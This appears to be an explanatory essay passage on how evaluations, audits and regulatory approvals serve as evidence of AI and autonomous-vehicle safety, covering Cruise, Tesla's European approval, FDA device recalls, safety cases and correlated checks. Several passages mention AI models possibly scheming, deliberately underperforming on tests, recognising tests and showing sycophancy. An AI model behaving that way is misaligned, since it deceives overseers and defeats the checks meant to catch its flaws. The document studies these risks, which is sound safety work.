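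The commission was right that 790,000 miles is very little driving, but that also makes the record weak evidence of safety. Even if Cruise's cars had driven that far without injuring anyone, their true rate could, by the rule of three, have been as high as 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. The commission's approval was good evidence that Cruise had a complete safety plan, but it added almost nothing to the DMV's permit as evidence of how safely the cars drove.

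Less than eight weeks later, on 2 October, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) states that on 3 October Cruise showed officials a video that ended at the first stop, without telling them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October.

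On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the grounds that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Under the commission's rules, the suspension automatically halted the paid service too.

One crash is little evidence about how often a fleet crashes, but the DMV concluded from it that the cars might be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian was involved in an incident. The DMV also suspended Cruise's testing permit, because the test cars might have the same fault. The power to withdraw approval is of little use if the company controls what the regulator sees. The DMV acted within two weeks of seeing the full video, but it might have acted much later, or not at all, if no other agency had known what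 happened.

### Tesla's driver assistance in Europe

In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for use in the Netherlands. The system steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. Europe requires approval before sale, while in the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and regulators check them later.

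Because the system did not fit existing rules, it went through a procedure for new technology. The Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) explains that the applicant must show that its product is at least as safe as the current rules require. This is a comparison, like the FDA's substantial equivalence, but RDW demanded a good deal of evidence. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW, over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. RDW compared the data from test cars with data from recent Teslas that lacked the system, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

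Outsiders cannot check this work. In May, a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*, said the Dutch authorities had released no data to explain the approval. RDW's general manager had told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively". Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) then reported that Tesla had given Dutch and Swedish officials safety statistics that independent researchers called misleading marketing. RDW says it verified the data it used and did not rely on Tesla's information alone.

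RDW has also weakened its public claim. It originally announced that the system was "safer than other driver assistance systems", but by June it said the system was "at least as safe". Both times, it attributed this to strict monitoring of the driver. The claim therefore applies to a car with an attentive driver, and the approval is not evidence that the software could drive safely alone.

By the time of the June statement, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system since approval, "without any relevant incidents". If drivers without the system have one fatal crash every 200 million kilometres, an equally safe system would have an 89% chance of no fatal crashes over that distance, and a system with twice the rate of fatal crashes would have a 79% chance. The record is therefore weak evidence about fatal crashes, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.13. It is much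 better evidence about minor collisions, provided that RDW counts them as relevant.

Other authorities raised more specific doubts. Traficom asked whether drivers could regain control quickly enough on slippery roads, and how the system would overtake on winding ones. It also noted that drivers could set the system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Sweden's transport administration recommended a vote against EU-wide approval unless certain conditions were met, Just Auto reported in June. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, wrote to ministers that no public evidence supported the claimed benefit, and that American authorities were investigating the US version for running red lights. But RDW says that the two versions are not comparable, so the US version's safety record, good or bad, is weak evidence about the European one.

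In November, the Dutch regulator RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested. The changes cut the speeding margin from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, and the system became "Tesla Assisted Driving". Finland approved it about a week later, as Euronews reported in *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch. The member states may vote on EU-wide approval on that date, though ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) describes it only as a possibility.

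### Weak approval or good supervision?

The lower speeding margin might mean that the April approval was too lenient, or that supervision after approval was working. Recalls are ambiguous in the same way. If manufacturers recall only products with real flaws,

share of products recalled = share that are flawed × share of flawed products that someone catches

A recall rate of 6% could mean that 6% of approved products are flawed and regulators and manufacturers catch them all, or that 30% are flawed and they catch one in five. A low rate is reassuring only if there is separate evidence that someone is looking for flaws.

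Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investor pressure may lead these companies to launch too soon. But large companies may also sell more units, so more doctors have a chance to notice a fault. This makes it hard to tell whether the extra recalls reflect worse devices or wider use.

The timing and cause of a recall can help show whether clearance missed a flaw. If a manufacturer recalls a device for diagnostic errors a few months after clearance and has not changed it since, the flaw was probably there at clearance, and better testing might have found it. The early recalls are therefore some evidence that 510(k) clearance misses flaws, as Lee and colleagues argue. With Cruise, both readings are partly right, because the commission set no standard for driving and the DMV acted quickly once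 it had the facts.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody can observe how refused products would have performed. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page lists only authorised devices. Suppose that 6% of approved devices are flawed. If 6% of submitted devices were also flawed, the review did not lower the share of flawed devices, and an approval has a likelihood ratio of 1. If 30% were flawed and the FDA refused no sound ones, the ratio is 6.7. The recall records would look the same in both cases. Some companies may also have held back their worst devices because they expected a refusal, a benefit of regulation that recall studies cannot measure.

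### Open-ended uses and planned changes

A general-purpose model is harder to approve on this kind of evidence. A tumour-detection device does one task, and researchers can compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses. Tesla's system does a broader task, but officials can still count kilometres and collisions. Within an hour, Heron might summarise a patient's notes, advise on a drug dose and explain a pathogen. No predicate does all of that, and good performance on one of these tasks is weak evidence of good performance on another.

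Existing rules already fit some AI poorly. Traficom notes that Tesla needed individual exemptions partly because the law was written for separate functions, while Tesla uses a single end-to-end system for everything. Unexpected uses cause problems even for narrow devices. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems. These problems include users not operating a device as its maker expected. With a general-purpose model, the makers cannot even list the expected uses.

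Frequent updates make evidence gathered after launch out of date. Recalled AI devices had been on the market for a median of 458 days. A model updated as often as GPT-4o, which had five major updates in about a year, would have gone through about six in that time, so customers would be using a different version by the time anyone found a flaw in the approved one.

The FDA lets device manufacturers seek approval for future changes through a predetermined change control plan. It issued final guidance on these plans in August 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. In its application, a manufacturer describes its intended changes, how it will test each one, and the results the changed device must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The approval then covers both the version that officials saw and the procedure for producing new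 ones.

Testing each update as planned could preserve much of an approval's value. Suppose Heron's hospital product has a 94% chance of being sound when the FDA authorises it, and each of six updates has a 5% chance of adding a serious flaw. Without retesting, the chance that the product is still sound after all six updates is 69%. If the planned tests catch 80% of the new flaws and the developer fixes them, the chance is 88%.

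A plan works best for changes that the developer can foresee, such as retraining a scan reader for a new type of scanner. A plan without a test for sycophancy, which OpenAI's own release tests also lacked, would not have stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The changes must also stay within the device's intended use, so Heron's developer could not use a plan for reading scans to add advice on treatment. As another remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest making clearances expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. An expiry date would force a developer to re-examine a product that has changed in ways its plan did not cover, but a model that changes every few months would need a very early date.

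## How the three kinds of evidence compare and combine

Heron's developer may eventually be able to cite an evaluation, an audit and an approval. The table compares their usual forms, though each has many exceptions.

| | Evaluation | Audit | Regulatory approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim it supports | The model did or did not show some ability or behaviour under the test conditions | The company's statements are true, or its practices meet stated criteria | The product met the legal criteria for sale or use |
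| Object examined | One version of a model or system | Records, staff and practices, and sometimes models | The company's application, and sometimes the product |
| Who gathers the evidence | The developer or outside testers | The auditor, often from material the company supplies | Mostly the company, sometimes with tests by officials or an accredited body |
| Usual access | Full for the developer's staff; often only an ordinary user's for outsiders | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the law lets officials demand |
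| Most likely error | Missing a rare harm, or an ability that the testers failed to draw out | Believing the company, or confirming something that matters little | Correctly applying criteria that are too weak |
| When it goes out of date | At the next change to the model or its safeguards | Within days or weeks for findings about systems; later for findings about governance | In law, when it expires or officials withdraw it; as evidence, when the product changes |
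| After a failure | The developer decides whether to fix, restrict or release the model | The auditor reports the problem if the contract allows, and the company decides what to do | The company may not sell the product until it satisfies the authority |

The dates for audits are based on the work of Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to monitor fast-changing software continuously and periodically review things that change more slowly, such as a company's safety culture.

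### Is an approval the strongest evidence?

People often rank the checks by how official they are, putting approval above audit and audit above evaluation. The argument for this ranking is plausible. An auditor reads the test results and a regulator reads the auditor's report, so later checks seem to include earlier ones. Auditors are also more independent than the developer's own testers, and regulators are more independent still and have powers that nobody else has. If all of this were true, an approval would reflect everything the testers and auditors had found, with less bias and some additional evidence.

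Later checks often leave out what earlier ones covered. The California commission that let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco set no standard for how well the cars drove. China's registration test doesn't cover pathogens, so a good pathogen evaluation has no effect on the result. An approval that depends entirely on a company's file can't be more informative than the file, and it may be less informative, because officials who read every test result may announce only a yes or a no. For example, if Heron gives no unacceptable answers to 10,000 questions, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.03%. If an authority then approves Heron under a rule that allows 10%, a customer who sees only the approval knows much less than one who sees the test result.

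Independence has a narrower benefit than the ranking assumes. It makes examiners more willing to report a flaw, but no better at finding one. Suppose Heron's own red team finds 90% of flaws and the developer publishes 90% of what the team finds. An independent firm with only a user's access finds 30% and publishes everything. If 95% of sound models pass either check, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 5 from the developer's team and about 1.4 from the independent firm. The developer would have to suppress about two-thirds of its team's findings before the independent firm's result became the better evidence. (Outsiders usually can't tell how much a developer suppresses, which is a good reason to want independent testers with better access.)

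Legal powers produce evidence only when officials use them, and only about the harms that officials investigate. A narrow evaluation can therefore easily be stronger evidence than a broad approval. For example, the earlier red team found the planted pathogen flaw in 18 of 20 campaigns. If it never breaks a sound model, its failure to break the real Heron raises the probability that Heron is sound on this point from 80% to 98%. Approval by an authority that checks paperwork and refuses only 2% of applications would raise that probability from 80% to at most 82%.

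The red team's result and the approval of the diagnostic product support different claims, so neither is stronger evidence in general. A customer who is worried about pathogens should prefer the red team's result. A hospital that wants to know how often Heron misses a tumour would learn nothing from that result, but might learn a little from even a weak approval.

The ranking is right about some approvals. The Dutch vehicle authority ran its own tests of Tesla's driver-assistance system and could have kept it off the country's roads, and no private evaluator could have done both. Someone who knows only what type of check was done also has some reason to prefer an approval, since regulators can demand results a company would rather hide. But that advantage comes from testing products and refusing bad ones, so the ranking is no further help to a reader who knows what officials tested and how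 often they refused approval.

### When one check relies on another

An auditor or regulator who relies on the developer's test results produces derived evidence, meaning evidence that depends on an earlier check. How much this evidence adds depends on what the reader already knows.

Suppose Heron's developer runs the lenient check, which passes 95% of sound models and 50% of flawed ones, and puts the result in a file for the regulator. If the regulator approves every model whose file shows a pass, the approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 for anyone who has seen the file, because sound and flawed models that pass are equally certain to be approved.

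The regulator adds evidence if it also runs its own tests. As before, the developers' tests pass 760 sound models and 100 flawed ones out of 1,000. If the regulator's tests then pass 95% of those sound models and 50% of those flawed ones, 722 sound and 50 flawed models are approved. For someone who has already seen the file, the approval has a ratio of 1.9 (95% divided by 50%). The 50% must be the rate for flawed models that have already passed the developers' tests, which may be harder to catch than flawed models in general.

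Many readers can't see the file. Anthropic says it doesn't publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These readers can learn from even an approval that merely repeats the file, because it shows that the file recorded a pass.

| What the reader knows beforehand | Approval follows the file | Regulator also runs its own tests |
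|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the file | Ratio 1.9; probability rises from 80% to 88% | Ratio 3.6; probability rises from 80% to 94% |
| The file shows a pass | Ratio 1; probability stays at 88% | Ratio 1.9; probability rises from 88% to 94% |

Both readers end up equally confident. It is a mistake to become more confident on hearing about the approval and then more confident again on learning that the developer's tests were favourable, because the approval already implied that they were. Details in the file could still change the reader's mind, such as the developer having tested only 250 prompts.

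*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives a general formula for what a second piece of evidence, E2, adds to a first, E1, in support of a claim C:

P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

The left side is the factor by which the second piece of evidence multiplies the probability of the claim. It is large when E2 is unlikely given E1 alone but likely if the claim is also true. In the example where the regulator runs its own tests, it approves 95% of sound models with a passing file and 89.8% of all models with one. The factor is about 1.06, which raises the probability from 88.4% to 93.5%. If the regulator instead approves every model with a passing file, both figures are 100% and the factor is 1.

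METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports include both derived and new evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Such a review can show whether a company's conclusions follow from the facts it gives, but if those facts are wrong, the reviewers' conclusions will probably be wrong too.

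In May, by contrast, METR considered Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate, and said that with only the company's evidence it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, citing its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Someone who had read only Anthropic's report would have learned something new from METR's agreement.

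### How a safety case combines checks

The three kinds of evidence support different claims, so a developer can't simply add them up. It can combine them in a safety case, which sets out an argument and shows which step each piece of evidence supports. The aerospace, nuclear and car industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) argues that AI developers should borrow more of those industries' methods.

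The developer starts with a main claim and breaks it into sub-claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. It also states the assumptions that connect the steps. Anyone reviewing the case then looks for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. Take the claim that, for the next six months, Heron's public chatbot will give no novice real help with making a dangerous pathogen. A small safety case might look like this:

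| Sub-claim | Check that could support it | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows the ways in which a novice would seek help | Audit: outside biologists review the list | Novices find a route that nobody listed |
| Heron's safeguards block those requests | Evaluation: a red team attacks them, with positive controls | The team gave up sooner than a real attacker would |
| The safeguards run on every conversation | Audit: examination of logs and settings | Some traffic bypasses the filters |
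| The public uses the version that the team tested | Audit: comparison of the two versions | The developer changed a filter just before launch |
| The developer will not weaken the safeguards for six months | Approval: officials make the safeguards a condition of sale and inspect | Nobody inspects |

No single check could support the whole argument. The red team can't tell whether the developer will weaken a filter next month, and an official who requires the filters may not know whether they work.

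*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is direct evidence that a claim is false, such as a working protocol that a novice obtained from Heron. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence itself, for example by showing that the red team's grader missed half of the harmful answers. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence, though sound, doesn't support the conclusion. For example, the red team's results might be accurate for conversations with the filters on but provide no evidence about conversations without them.

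Something like this happened at Anthropic. In May 2025, the company first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a disclosure in the company's August 2026 risk report that, until April 2026, the filters had not run on some of its chats with contractors. How much danger this created depends on who the contractors were and what they asked. A red team that attacked the public product during those eleven months could have tested the filters thoroughly and still missed the gap, but an auditor who compared the filter records with the traffic records would have had a good chance of finding it.

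An approval could also cover the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart want developers to defend. Under their proposal, outside experts would review the developer's reasons for these assumptions, and the regulator could stop the developer from continuing if the experts found the reasons inadequate. An approval would then show both that a model had passed its tests and that experts had accepted the reasons for relying on those tests.

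### How confident should a safety case make anyone?

If every step of an argument has to hold, doubts add up quickly. Suppose a reader is 90% confident of the first sub-claim about Heron, 95% of the second, 70% of the third, 95% of the fourth and 90% of the fifth. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all five are true is 51%. A second red team that raised confidence in the safeguards from 95% to 99% would increase that probability to 53%. An audit of the logs that raised confidence in the third sub-claim from 70% to 95% would increase it to 69%. A developer that already has a good evaluation will therefore often gain more from a different kind of check than from another evaluation.

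*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the same arithmetic to a hypothetical argument about cyberattacks. One claim in the argument is that a developer could detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. This requires monitors to notice the attack within a day, staff to revise the safety case in time, and the company to shut the model down within a day of learning that its safety claim is false. The evidence for the last step is a successful rehearsal of the emergency procedure. The defeater is that executives might be unwilling to bear the cost of a shutdown in a real emergency.

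For illustration, the paper assigns probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% to the three steps. Multiplying them gives 43%, assuming the doubts are independent and everything else in the argument is certain. A more cautious method subtracts the sum of the doubts (40%, 10% and 20%) from 100%. The result, 30%, is the lowest the probability could be, however the doubts are related. For a fragment of a safety case with seven components, the paper found that 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

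These totals measure how well the argument supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may be true even if the argument fails. Heron might never help a novice with a pathogen despite a gap in its filters, because no novice happens to ask while the filters are off. In its May review, METR rejected Anthropic's argument but accepted the company's conclusion.

Doubts also accumulate more slowly when a developer has several separate reasons for the same claim. One of the eight main claims about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four grounds for this: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained these models, and its tests of them. It claims that each makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat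 unlikely". The overall claim can reasonably be stronger than any of the four grounds, provided that they don't share a weakness. They may share one, since Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Google DeepMind's argument about scheming had a similar structure. The company argued that a model would need both exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm through scheming, so showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked either would be enough to rule out that harm. A reader who was 80% confident that the model lacked each, with independent doubts about the two, could be 96% confident that it lacked at least one. But if the reader saw a 70% chance that severe harm requires both, the whole argument would support only 67% confidence that the model couldn't cause it.

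*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* disputes this premise with two cases. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Neither case required stealth, because the changes went through ordinary channels and the usual controls failed. The CrowdStrike case is a strong objection, but the Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, so it mainly shows how fast such an error can spread.

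The hardest part of all these calculations is finding the probabilities to put into them. In the 2025 paper, a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave estimates, with each copy playing an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies then saw a summary of one another's answers and revised their own, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers had become known, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those from the forecasting site Metaculus.

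The panel put seven of the eight defeaters in the cyberattack argument at between 62% and 73%. It put the other, the possibility that models would scheme to defeat the training that testers use to draw out their abilities, at 19%. The estimates varied little when the researchers repeated the process, but this shows only that the method is consistent. Copies of one model are likely to share its errors, and success at forecasting public events is weak evidence that a model can judge whether executives would switch off a profitable product.

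Safety engineers are mostly sceptical of such figures. In interviews that the paper cites, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the method that the paper used, attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend using them for comparisons. In the cyberattack example, raising confidence in the monitoring from 60% to 90% would lift the total from 43% to 65%, while making the shutdown certain would lift it only to 54%. A developer could conclude from this that it should improve its monitoring first, even if it didn't believe any of the totals.

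Confidence should also change once people are using the system. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) attach a measurable indicator to a claim and update confidence in the claim as data arrive. They divide confidence into belief (r/(r + s + 2)), disbelief (s/(r + s + 2)) and uncertainty (2/(r + s + 2)), where r is the number of successes and s is the number of failures. A detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106 gets 95.6% belief, 4.3% disbelief and 0.1% uncertainty. With nine found and one missed, the uncertainty would be 17% because there is much less evidence.

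Their rule raises confidence gradually while the indicator stays within its limit and cuts it immediately after a violation. It is deliberately more cautious than Bayes' rule, and so far they have demonstrated it only in a driving simulator. Heron's developer could use the share of conversations on which the filters ran as an indicator, which would also have been useful for Anthropic to track in 2025.

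### One-sided arguments and appointed critics

A developer that writes its own safety case knows which conclusion it wants, and this can influence its choices. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calls this motivated reasoning and gives the example of a developer that hopes to show its model is bad at hacking, and so may choose test tasks that are unlikely to reveal the ability. This can happen without dishonesty, because each choice can seem reasonable even when the choices together favour the product.

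The paper's answer is to have other people attack the case too. The team that writes it looks for weaknesses first, followed by colleagues who had no part in it and then outsiders. The paper compares the developer to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little damage because the prosecutor is biased in the other direction. It also cites a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved in the review attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

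The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case took on this role and made three arguments in trying to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. The first was that the company's tests could not establish that the model lacked the abilities in question, partly because nobody had ruled out that it was deliberately underperforming. The second was that overseeing an AI system is unlike overseeing an employee, because the system works faster and can produce more than people can review. The third was that tests of a product are never enough for a decision this serious without evidence about the company's processes and organisation, of the kind normally used in aviation and nuclear power. This is a strong reason to combine evaluations with audits.

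A developer's safety case is usually tested less rigorously than a case in court. A prosecutor has legal means of obtaining evidence, and an independent judge controls the trial. An AI developer usually decides for itself whether its safety case is good enough, and critics see only what it shows them. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case worked mainly from published documents and couldn't tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy the model. METR had private material for its May review and noticed, among other things, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. A regulator could act as the judge by withholding approval until the developer has answered the critics' main objections.

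The 2025 paper leaves open whether answering an objection should only restore confidence to its earlier level or raise it further. The likelihood ratio gives a way to decide, because a determined attack on a safety case is a check. Suppose reviewers would find a fatal objection to 60% of cases whose main claim is false and to 10% of those whose main claim is true. Cases would then survive 40% of the time when the claim is false and 90% of the time when it is true, a ratio of 2.25, so surviving would raise the probability of Heron's claim from 80% to 90%. If reviewers rarely find fatal objections to any case, surviving their review would barely raise the probability, however many small points the developer answered.

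A well-argued safety case may also be weaker evidence than it used to be, because it has become easier to produce one for a flawed model. Engineers once had to understand a system to write a good safety case for it, so the document was evidence of their understanding. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that developers now work under great time pressure and increasingly use AI to write these documents, which can look coherent even if nobody at the company understands the argument.

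They propose that whoever approves a deployment should have to show they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it, and revise it. That person would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. The researchers tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. This led them to change both the system and the safety case, which suggests that the method can expose weak points. They also designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet.

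## Why many checks can amount to few

A developer can also collect several checks that support the same claim. Suppose five organisations have each looked for one serious flaw in Heron, and none has found it. Five passes are much better evidence than one if each organisation had an independent chance of finding the flaw, but only slightly better if whatever hid it from one would have hidden it from all.

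### Five checks with one blind spot

Suppose five organisations each check a model for a flaw, and each check has a 30% chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, all five checks miss the flaw 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). Now suppose 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a shared cause. For example, all five organisations may write their test requests in English, and there may be a 20% chance that the flaw appears only in other languages. All five checks would then miss the flaw at least 20% of the time. A flaw that several checks overlook for the same reason is called a common-cause miss.

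Reliability engineers have modelled such misses since the 1970s, and Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply their model to AI audits. Let γ be the probability that the shared cause hides the flaw from every check. If it does not, each check misses the flaw independently with probability q. The probability that all k checks miss the flaw is then

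γ + (1 − γ)q^k

Suppose there is a 20% chance (γ = 0.2) that all the checks miss a flaw for a shared reason, and that otherwise each check misses it independently with probability q = 0.125. A single check then misses the flaw 30% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). Five checks all miss it about 20% of the time, almost always for the shared reason, since q^5 is only about 0.00003. If the five checks were fully independent and each still missed the flaw 30% of the time, all five would miss it only about 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). The shared reason therefore makes a joint miss more than 80 times as likely.

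The table also shows how confident a reader should be that Heron is sound after it passes every check, assuming the reader was 80% confident beforehand and sound models always pass.

| Checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared cause | Heron is sound, if independent | Heron is sound, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
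| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% | 99.3% | 95.2% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20.0% | 99.9% | 95.2% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 20.0% | over 99.9% | 95.2% |

Further checks of the same kind reduce only the q^k part of the formula. They cannot bring the total below γ, because another thousand requests in English would not reveal a flaw that appears only in Swahili.

### The effective number of checks

The effective number of checks is how many fully independent checks would carry the same information as a set of overlapping ones. The design-effect formula, which earlier corrected for similar prompts, gives an estimate of it:

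effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of checks and ρ is the correlation between their misses. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. If ρ is 0.5, five checks are worth 1.7 independent ones, 20 are worth 1.9, and the limit is two.

In the common-cause model, the correlation is γ(1 − q) / [γ + (1 − γ)q], or 0.58 for Heron's five checks. At that correlation, the five checks are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 1.7. These equivalents are approximate because they are based on how much averaging several results reduces error, not on how often every check misses the same flaw.

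### Programs and judges that fail together

The classic evidence against assuming independence comes from software. Some engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately, so that the programs could vote on each answer. This would work very well if separately written programs rarely made the same mistake. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In their experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a simple missile-defence program from the same specification. The students were not allowed to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.

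The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. That was about ten times as many shared failures as expected if the programs had failed independently.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is not true when a computer rounds its numbers. The shared faults turned up at both universities, and the student with the most experience of this type of program made several of them. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem might be harder than others, so that people who had never spoken to each other made mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the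 specification.

Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of misdescribing it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and found the same pattern. They gave the agents the original specification and ran the 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

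The table is based on the common-cause model, in which some flaws are invisible to every check. If flaws instead range smoothly from easy to hard to detect, adding checks always reduces the chance that all of them miss a flaw, but slowly. With the same 30% miss rate and correlation of 0.58, under a standard model of varying difficulty, five checks all miss a flaw 13% of the time, and ten checks 9%. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that comparing checks in pairs cannot distinguish the two models, because both predict the same overlap between any two checks. Under either model, five correlated checks are far weaker than five independent ones.

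AI models that grade other models' answers also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of the 1,000 questions, the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models like them could not raise that number above about 2.6.

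The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A panel of nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, rather than the 0.02% expected with independent errors.

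Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies, and a panel of the best judge from each family was worth only 1.9 votes. When Kohli asked all nine judges to reason step by step before answering, their errors became more alike.

Some questions were ambiguous, so the judges may sometimes have agreed on a reasonable answer that most people had rejected. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. On a task closer to grading, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, it was worth 2.0. None of the tasks was a safety audit, and several judges, such as GPT-4o, are now old. The study is therefore good evidence that different brand names do not guarantee independence, but weaker evidence of how many votes a panel of today's graders would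 be worth.

### What AI checks have in common

Five checks on Heron could easily share more than a language:

| What the checks share | How it could hide a flaw from all of them |
|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | The questions do not cover the flaw, or the developer has trained Heron on them |
| Access and documents from the developer | Every outsider gets the same unrepresentative version or the same inaccurate records |
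| Evaluation software | The same bug ends every long task early, before the dangerous ability appears |
| AI graders from Heron's own model family | The graders fail to recognise the same harmful answers that Heron fails to recognise |
| A list of risks | Nobody tests for a harm that is not on the list |

An approval based on the developer's file repeats any errors in it, and auditors who all depend on the developer for payment may all keep quiet about the same problem.

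Readers could see some of this overlap if auditors described their work in enough detail. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist that covers how much access the auditor had and whether any part of the system was off limits. If three audits of Heron all listed the same part as off limits, a reader would know that none of them could have found a flaw in that part.

A shared list of risks is harder to notice because every report can look complete. If ten outside organisations had perfectly repeated the tests that missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, OpenAI would have received ten more favourable results without gaining any further evidence about the flaw.

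### Grading an audit's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three questions:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What technology do the auditor and the audited system share? | Who could alter the evidence without detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent itself, because the evidence is its own account |
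| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | A different version of the model, but some of the same tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or provider, who control the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company hires | At most a cloud service | Only a provider that fabricates records before anyone signs them |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI components, and the auditor gets its data separately | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware that produces the records |

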